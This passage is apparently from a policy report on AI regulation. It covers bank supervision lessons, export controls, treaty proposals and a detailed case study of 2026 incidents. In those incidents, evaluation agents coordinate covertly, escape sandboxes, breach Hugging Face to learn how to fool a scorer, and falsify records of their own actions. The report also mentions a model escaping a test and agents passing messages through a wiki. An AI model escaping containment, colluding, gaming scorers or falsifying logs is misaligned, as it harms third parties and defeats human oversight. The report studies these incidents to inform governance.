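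The Federal Reserve (2023) then reviewed its own supervision. According to its summary, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. From 2017 through 2021 they rated its management satisfactory while repeatedly recording poor risk management. Staff spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

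The Federal Reserve blamed a culture in which supervisors sought consensus and kept collecting evidence when they needed to act. Policy had also shifted towards reducing the burden on banks and requiring more proof from supervisors. A new team took over in 2021 as the bank grew, but it inherited the satisfactory rating and hesitated to overturn it so soon. The stricter rules for large banks came with a long transition period. In 2022 one of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

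The review has limits, because Federal Reserve staff wrote it in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight, although none of them had directly supervised the bank. But earlier reviews had already made its main criticism, that supervisors found problems without demanding quick fixes. The Federal Reserve says that reviews after the 2008 financial crisis described this pattern, and that its inspector general saw it in 35 smaller bank failures.

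A bank failure is much easier to see than a failure that supervisors prevented, so these cases could make supervision look worse than it is. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Supervision seems to help on average, but it can fail badly when a company changes quickly.

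AI developers also change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to its own list of revisions. A supervisor who took seven months to draft an objection to the first version would have finished after the fifth was published.

One remedy is to make some responses automatic. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's reported capital looked adequate until it failed. An automatic rule for AI could instead be triggered by an event. If an agent escaped from a test, for example, the developer would have to suspend similar tests until the supervisor agreed to a restart. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work, and it would give the developer a reason to argue that the agent had not escaped.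 But nobody would have to spend months building a consensus before the tests were suspended.

### Small developers, company evidence and large incumbents

A spending threshold misses danger from cheaper models. At the rate of efficiency gains discussed earlier, matching a $300 million training run would cost about $33 million two years later. Many companies could afford that while spending far less than $1 billion a year. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, its users may spend almost nothing on development.

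Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company supervision might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and would still supervise the largest developers, because new kinds of danger should appear there first. This is a reasonable case for using supervision as an early warning system, but a warning helps only if society can prepare before similar models become cheap.

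Supervisors also depend on what the company tells them. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank's managers did not give their board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that they switched to less conservative assumptions when the bank failed its internal stress tests. An AI developer could similarly choose easier tests.

Even an honest AI company could mislead its supervisor. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence. Managers could then pass on a false report in good faith. A supervisor would need to run some tests itself and speak to staff without their managers present. Embedded evaluators could help, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some. But a government agency would have to hire people with skills that developers pay very high salaries for.

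Supervision may also protect the companies it covers. Customers may treat a supervised developer as officially safe, and examiners who spend years with the same few companies may come to see new competitors as a nuisance. Self-regulation has a similar problem. The accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and large companies may choose ones that suit themselves.

A high threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, which is Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reply. But it also gives a developer spending $990 million a good reason not to spend another $20 million. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by adding duties gradually as spending rises. The Federal Reserve suggests an entrance examination for banks growing towards a stricter category, so that supervisors know the bank before the new rules apply. The proposed AI trigger would allow something similar because it counts planned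 spending, so an examiner could arrive before the developer had spent the money.

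## Export controls and international limits

An American supervisor could send examiners into OpenAI but not into DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Two approaches to AI oversight respond to this problem by treating AI as a matter of power between states. One seeks a national advantage by having American companies develop AI as fast as they can while the government keeps the best chips from China. The other seeks limits shared by all countries, from a negotiated slowdown to a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence).

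These aims are nearly opposite, but both approaches assume that advanced AI depends on scarce inputs that states can count, most obviously chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect who gets computing power.

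Racing to build a powerful AI system makes sense only if whoever builds it controls it, since otherwise winning brings little advantage. Shared limits depend on rivals being able to verify each other's restraint, because a country that suspects cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

### The case for staying ahead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American AI companies with a substantial lead are "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was thinking partly of cyberattacks. A country with better models than its attackers can hope to find and repair its security flaws first.

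Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more detailed argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, so a country that could not get them would fall behind. He thought more efficient training methods would not change this, because companies spend the savings on training better models.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate discussed earlier, a country with a tenth of America's computing power will match today's American models in about two years. By then American developers will have had the same two years of improvements. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead but cannot cap what China eventually builds. They also limit how much a country can use a model it already has, since a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth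 as many copies of the same AI agent.

DeepSeek's history supports both sides of the debate over export controls. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Nvidia had designed those chips for China to fall just within the US export limits at the time. But DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money.

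Limits on chips do not stop anyone from downloading a capable open-weight AI model, and many of the strongest now come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate relies on benchmarks, which developers can train for, so the real gap may be larger. Still, protection that lasts a few months is much weaker than Bessent's description suggests.

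### Chips that reach China anyway

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. He said the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

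Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A government can't judge from a range that wide whether its controls are working.

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, shows how slowly enforcement can move. Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Huang testified that this followed trouble inspecting some shipments. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce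 agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

Legal sales approved by the US government could have weakened its export controls far more than smuggling did. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

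A Chinese company can also rent chips without importing any. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Chinese companies trained increasingly capable models in Southeast Asian data centres full of American chips. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November, and Congress is close to going further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill:

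| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, by location or by inventory |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls abroad |

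Lau and colleagues describe a stricter version of the AI Overwatch Act that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Nvidia and other companies used to say that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. One method researchers have proposed uses the speed of light to limit where a chip could be. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

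Location reporting would catch a smuggled chip, but not one rented remotely. A chip in Malaysia would correctly report its location while it trained a model for a company in Beijing. To prevent that, the data centre's operator has to find out who the customer really is, and officials have to check that it did.

### Where AI differs from a nuclear weapon

Both supporters of developing advanced AI and those who want to limit it compare it to nuclear weapons. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, instead cites Ronald Reagan's negotiation of a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

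A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and physics sets a minimum amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. By contrast, the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If a model takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency triples each year, the same model will take about 11,000 chips in two years and about 1,200 in four. Treaty inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller collections of chips, although efficiency might improve more slowly if the treaty also stopped companies from running the experiments that produce better methods.

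Instruments on other continents can detect the vibrations from a nuclear test. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide, because it uses as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite images. But the images cannot show whether the building is being used to train a dangerous model or to stream films. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with buildings they have never visited, and before 1991 they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

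Civilian and military uranium are easier to tell apart than civilian and military AI. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent, so an inspector can distinguish them by measuring a sample. The same AI model can find a security flaw for a hospital that wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because much of the equipment used to make them can also make vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

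AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors cannot count the copies, but running the model still requires expensive hardware, so counting chips remains useful after a theft.

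Sanders's example is better evidence that rival governments can agree to limits on AI than that they can verify them. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 removed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile factories. This shows that governments that deeply distrust each other can still agree to inspections. But the inspectors were counting missiles, which are large and, unlike AI models, cannot be copied over the internet.

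### From a slower pace to a ban

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a milder limit than Sanders does. It calls for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host, as well as industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. There has been much less progress on the last two, and even the White House accord does not oblige anyone to delay a model. The industry also cannot easily coordinate alone, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break American antitrust law unless the government permits it.

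The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled that month, goes much further. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty," or forced dissolution, for companies.

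The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. Its sponsors would use the same chip controls as their opponents in the race, but for the opposite purpose.

The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress and would have to be reintroduced in the next. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Public opinion may be more favourable. A September poll by the Associated Press found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, though this does not show how many would support a ban. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, based on the nuclear freeze movement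 of the 1980s.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not how to slow it down. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. Later that month, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced further talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calling them the "AI Dialogue".

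The next round was due in November. Bessent said that month that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

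A warning channel is useful only if the government knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would each first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He thinks one likely reason for an alert is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The Hugging Face breach was that kind of event, but California's reporting law might not have covered it, and Congress is still considering a national reporting requirement. American officials could therefore learn about an incident from the news, at the same time as their counterparts in Beijing.

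Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The promise is sensible but hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered the decision or merely approved what the machine suggested. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

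The rivalry continued during the talks. The new rule on rented chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing called it "economic coercion". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

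### Winning with a system nobody controls

The race argument fails if the winner cannot control what it has built. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American developer, and so did the agent that, according to Australia's government, got into one of its health data portals. America's lead in AI protected neither target. If a much more capable system behaved the same way, which country had built it first would matter little to its victims.

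The best defense of export controls is that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of China and need six months to make a new system safe. They can pause for six months and still be three months ahead. If smuggled and rented chips have cut their lead to four months, the same pause leaves them two months behind. Supporters can add that the danger would remain if American developers lost the race, since a Chinese developer might build an equally uncontrollable system with fewer precautions.

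This is a good argument for export controls, but not for racing. The time gained through the controls is useful only if developers spend it on safety, and a government that promises to "encourage" superintelligence has not asked them to do so. Its rival may also respond to the controls by working faster, which would shrink the lead before anyone could benefit from it.

### A ban that inspectors cannot apply

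A ban on superintelligence has to define superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement describes AI that *exceeds* human performance in *most* domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) covers AI that can *match or exceed* human performance across *a broad range* of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second description is much wider, and a prosecutor who read it literally might argue that some models already on sale are illegal.

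The bill's provision on models that could destroy humanity has a different problem, because nobody can safely test for that ability. A developer might discover it only after training the model, even though the bill would ban the training itself. An honest company could then face punishment for an outcome it failed to predict, while a company that ran fewer tests would have fewer results to explain.

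Supporters of a ban can answer that inspectors do not need to recognise superintelligence if they can limit the resources needed to build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

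Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training in a year. They would need five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a group of chips too small to monitor could not easily exceed it. A compute limit is much easier to enforce than a definition of intelligence, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary AI work. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit, and companies have trained many stronger models since.

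The limit would also weaken over time as AI systems come to need less compute. The proposed treaty addresses this by restricting research into dangerous AI, including research that would make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a state can count chips but would struggle to stop researchers from thinking of better ways to use them. The treaty would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, which may still be worthwhile if people use the delay to learn how to control such a system.

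### The cost of a danger that never arrives

If advanced AI turns out to be controllable, a ban will have needlessly deprived people of medicines, cheaper services and better security software. Ending the ban would not restore the years lost by people who would have benefited from earlier treatment.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a one-year pause would cost the world $2 trillion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion. The pause is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should support the pause if it would remove more than a tenth of the risk, while someone who puts it at half a per cent should oppose it even if it would remove the risk completely. Supporters also have to show that the pause would reduce the danger rather than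 just postpone it by a year.

Export controls can also be needlessly expensive. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huang's main objection the strongest: keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. But Bessent says Chinese companies ordered few H200s even when they could get licences, because China is trying to develop its own chips. If so, Huawei may get much of that protected market even without US export controls.

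The best defense of a pause is that a government can end a mistaken one but may not be able to recall a system that has escaped human control. This is a strong reason to prefer a temporary limit when the danger is uncertain, but it supports only part of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would also ban superintelligence permanently. Even the bill's pause has no fixed end date, because it would last until a department that does not yet exist finishes writing its rules.

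## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of each approach

Lawmakers and researchers designed most of these approaches before any AI agent had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face makes it possible to compare them on the same facts.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program to attack and asks it to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the most its models could do. It kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct access to the internet, but they could still install software through an internal package service.

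Liu reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700, or 7 per cent of the total, took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the breach for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), puts the number launched in the tens of thousands, which would make the share smaller. They found that the unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

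### What the agents did

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models, and agents working on those tasks caused most of the trouble. They began leaving messages for each other on the package service, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of time, asking them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would help the group.

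Within hours the agents could produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had found the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first account said they were looking for the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

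Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and then joined it. One held back until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified records of their own actions. These falsifications were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer rather than people. Falsification is still a concern for a company that supervises its agents by reading such records.

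The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also used accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The report and the press coverage of it give this sequence:

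| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the package service; OpenAI opens a security incident, later rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
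| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for the request of 17 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, according to The Decoder. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, which is quick, but ten days after its agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

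Senator Hawley accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, even though a team had seen an agent using one in late May. Both accounts can be true, because the people who knew may not have made the decisions. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

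OpenAI also blames its training and its choice of safeguards. In some training runs, agents had received rewards after exploiting their surroundings in unintended ways, which may have reinforced the habit. OpenAI already used monitors to read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

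These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company under investigation, which reported them after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Alerts also help only if the people who receive them are convinced enough to act. The on-call staff received the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to work on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

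The reviewers agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The review covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One noted exception concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

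MeriTalk reports that Hawley objected to these limits in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. He complained that the investigators could not query the model behind 95 per cent of the activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not query the model either, and says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

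Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about OpenAI's management. State attorneys general may learn more because, unlike Wijk and colleagues, they do not need OpenAI to agree to their questions. California's has announced an investigation, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

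### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes another Anthropic test, in which a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to escape from an isolated system. The model escaped, then went beyond the researcher's request by finding a way to the wider internet. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and others had disclosed no similar incidents, but that some might still have occurred. Within weeks, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing.

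METR had warned of something like this. Between March and June, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The warning did not require any of the four companies to change its tests.

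People outside the company sometimes find an incident first. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had filled a dormant German wiki with roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used it in the spring to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks without saying anything. Notification was also late when an agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. An organization that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or warn the people whose data it holds.

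These cases show that agents can cause harm before release, but not how often released agents do. Several came from tests in which developers had removed safeguards, and OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks and far more time to think than its customers' agents get. Nobody has published how many similar tests ended without trouble, so there is no way to calculate a rate. The count of known incidents could also be too low, because companies may have missed some and kept quiet about others.

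### What the law required in July

California's SB 53 applies to models that a developer uses only internally, so it covered OpenAI's research model. But a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Because there were no deaths or injuries, the law's closest category was the one for models that deceive their developer. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But in the text CounselStack reproduces, the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI would have had a better defence in the requirement of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California State Senate press release had described the law much more broadly than its text, as requiring reports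 of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control".

SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework may still matter. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, around the time its staff first saw the unauthorised activity. The framework has sections on loss of control and on detecting critical incidents. If OpenAI broke a promise in it, California could fine the company even though the incident itself was not reportable.

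The position in Europe is less clear, because the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the main model in the breach was never put on the market. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that internal models can count as being on the market once a company builds them into working systems. It accepts an exception for models trained and used solely for scientific research. Whether OpenAI's model qualifies for that exception depends on how the company trained and used it, and OpenAI removed that information from the investigators' report.

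OpenAI may have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack, because that model was on the market. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. The Commission has confirmed that it received a report on the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but would not say when it arrived. The Next Web also reports that the Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August, after the breach, and that the unit responsible had 36 people.

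The table below covers only the rules in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face:

| Approach | Did a rule apply? | Who would have known? | What could they have done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating uses | No, because this was testing before release | No regulator; there was no deployer | Nothing |
| Human supervision | No legal duty | OpenAI's on-call staff, from 27 June | Stop the evaluation |
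| Approval before release | No; federal review was voluntary and concerned models awaiting release | Federal agencies, if OpenAI had offered them the model | Give advice |
| Liability | Yes, laws on hacking and negligence, though their fit was uncertain | Hugging Face, once it detected the intrusion | Sue, after finding out whose agents they were |
| Disclosure and audit | SB 53's framework duty; no incident report or audit required | OpenAI | California could fine a broken promise afterwards |
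| Self-regulation | Only OpenAI's own policies | An OpenAI team, from late May | Warn the leadership, which could stop the tests |
| Supervision of companies | No such law in force | No examiner existed | Nothing |
| Export controls and international limits | Chip controls, which did not restrict OpenAI's tests | No one | Nothing |

Only OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source. Hugging Face defended its own servers, but it could not switch off the agents, and it could not tell OpenAI to do so while it did not know they were OpenAI's.

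### What stronger rules could have changed

A law that regulates particular uses of AI could list "testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off" as a high-risk use and treat the developer as the deployer. Such a law would have covered ExploitGym. But the agents had begun leaving each other messages two months earlier, in a training run, so a rule for hacking tests might have missed the start of the problem.

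Requiring a licence for the test has a different weakness, which is that a regulator might well have approved the plans. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A condition that every such test must run under live monitoring would be more useful, because an inspector can check for monitoring without predicting the next flaw.

OpenAI could already shut its agents down, so a legal duty to have a kill switch would have made no difference on 27 June. The staff had a warning and decided it was not serious enough. OpenAI's new default is that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could require every developer to do the same and to record who decided to continue and why. This would interrupt some harmless tests, but that does much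 less harm than a hospital service going down.

Heavier liability, which several bills now propose, might have persuaded OpenAI to use its monitors on these tests from the beginning. It had already built them, so doing so would mainly have required computing power. But the threat of lawsuits would have had this effect only if managers saw the danger.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have achieved little by themselves. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July, before New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July or California's 15-day limit on 4 August. The definition of an incident matters more. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access in late May, even a 15-day limit would have expired by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the break-in. If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired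 on 8 July, in time to ask questions, but a 15-day limit would have expired a week after the attack peaked. Someone would also have needed the power to act on the report, which California's emergency office does not have.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB-1047 would have covered the breach. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six members of the House proposed mandatory security audits soon after OpenAI's disclosure. An auditor might have found that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its evaluations. But the first message appeared in May and the attack came in July, so a yearly audit could easily have missed both, and an embedded evaluator would have had a better chance of catching them.

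An international limit on training might have prevented the model from existing, but only by banning most of today's leading models along with it.

Supervision of the company fits the case best because it does not depend on a release, a customer or an injury. It would have been most useful on 5 July, when OpenAI had evidence that agents had obtained access they should not have had. OpenAI resumed testing within days. If it had needed an examiner's consent to restart, the examiner could have asked what else staff had seen since May. According to OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the incident could not have answered that, so the examiner would have had to ask the team that saw the message board.

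## How lawmakers described AI in hearings from 2023 to 2025

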